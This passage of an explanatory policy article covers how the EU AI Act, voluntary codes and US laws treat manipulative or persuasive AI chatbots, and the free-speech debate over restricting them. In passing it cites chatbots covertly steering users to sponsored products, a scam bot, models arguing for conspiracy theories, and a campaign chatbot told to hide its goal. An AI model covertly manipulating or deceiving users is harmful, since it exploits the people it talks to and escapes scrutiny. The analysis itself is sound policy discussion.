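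A restriction on lobbying is easier to enforce than one on deception, because a campaign is easier to recognise than a lie. But OpenAI's restriction, if applied literally, would cover the Hill Street parents' letter to the council, which a rule against deception would not. Neither kind of rule guarantees how a model will behave. In the conspiracy experiments, models from Anthropic and Google usually argued for the theory when asked.

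### What the law forbids

The EU's AI Act contains the best-known ban on manipulative AI. The main ban in Article 5, which has applied since February 2025, covers an AI system only if it meets all of these conditions:

1. It uses subliminal techniques, or purposefully manipulative or deceptive ones.
2. Its aim or effect is to distort people's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision.
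3. Someone makes a decision that they wouldn't otherwise have made.
4. The decision causes significant harm to somebody, or is reasonably likely to.

A separate clause covers systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a person's social or economic situation. It also requires significant harm.

The requirement of significant harm excludes many cases. A chatbot that secretly steers readers towards sponsored books might meet the first three conditions, but ending up with a slightly worse novel doesn't harm readers significantly. A romance-scam bot that empties someone's savings account would meet the requirement much more clearly. A chatbot that slants its advice about an election is harder to classify, because each voter may lose very little. Akbulut and colleagues point out that small harms to individuals can add up to a large harm to society. But without the requirement,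 regulators might have to decide whether ordinary advertisements and campaign speeches impair people's reasoning.

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary. Companies that sign it agree to assess and reduce systemic risks from their most capable models, including harmful manipulation, so they are supposed to look for the danger before anyone is hurt. In practice, this can require little of them. OpenAI's framework, for example, lists the risk but doesn't say what level of it would be unacceptable.

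Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the Act has required chatbot providers to make sure people know they are dealing with an AI. Telling people this had no effect on persuasion in the British experiment. Another EU law, Regulation 2024/900, requires political advertisements to name their sponsors and explain any targeting based on personal data. It doesn't cover chatbots, but *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* proposes it as a better model for regulating them.

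The United States has no comparable federal law. Two bills that would have required labels on AI-made content were introduced in 2023 but didn't pass, according to Stanford HAI's *Labeling AI-Generated Content May Not Change Its Persuasiveness*. Since 2019, California has banned using a bot to mislead people about its artificial identity in order to influence a sale or a vote. More than 20 states have laws on AI in election messages, but most concern fake images, audio or video of candidates, so they don't apply to a program that argues in text and is disclosed as a chatbot.

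### Free speech and useful advocacy

Any stricter law would have to answer the objection that free speech protects the right to persuade voters. In August 2025, a federal judge struck down a California law against deceptive AI-made election content because it violated the First Amendment. Speech is still protected when it is effective, and voters have an interest in hearing good arguments whoever drafts them. A stricter law could also be unfair to candidates with less money. AEI's *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion* notes that campaigns spent $1.9 billion on online political advertising in the 2024 election cycle, and suggests that cheap chatbots could help candidates who can't afford that.

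Supporters of restrictions can reply that chatbots differ from other speakers because one company or campaign can use them to hold millions of private conversations at once, and no opponent hears what each voter is told. This makes false claims harder to answer than those in a public speech. That is a good reason to make campaigns keep records that others can inspect. It is a weak reason to limit how well a model may argue, because such a limit would weaken an honest candidate's chatbot as much as a dishonest one's.

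Requiring campaigns to disclose what they have told a chatbot to do is easier to defend, because they can still make their case. But in the British experiment, people who read the chatbot's instructions found the campaign's methods less acceptable and supported stronger penalties against it. They may have been reacting partly to learning that the campaign had told the chatbot to hide its goal. A campaign that was open from the start might face less disapproval, but the experiment didn't test this.

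Disclosure also depends on what campaigns and companies choose to reveal. A company willing to steer its users covertly would have no reason to report its model's instructions accurately, so a disclosure rule would need outside auditors who could compare the reported instructions with the ones the model actually receives.
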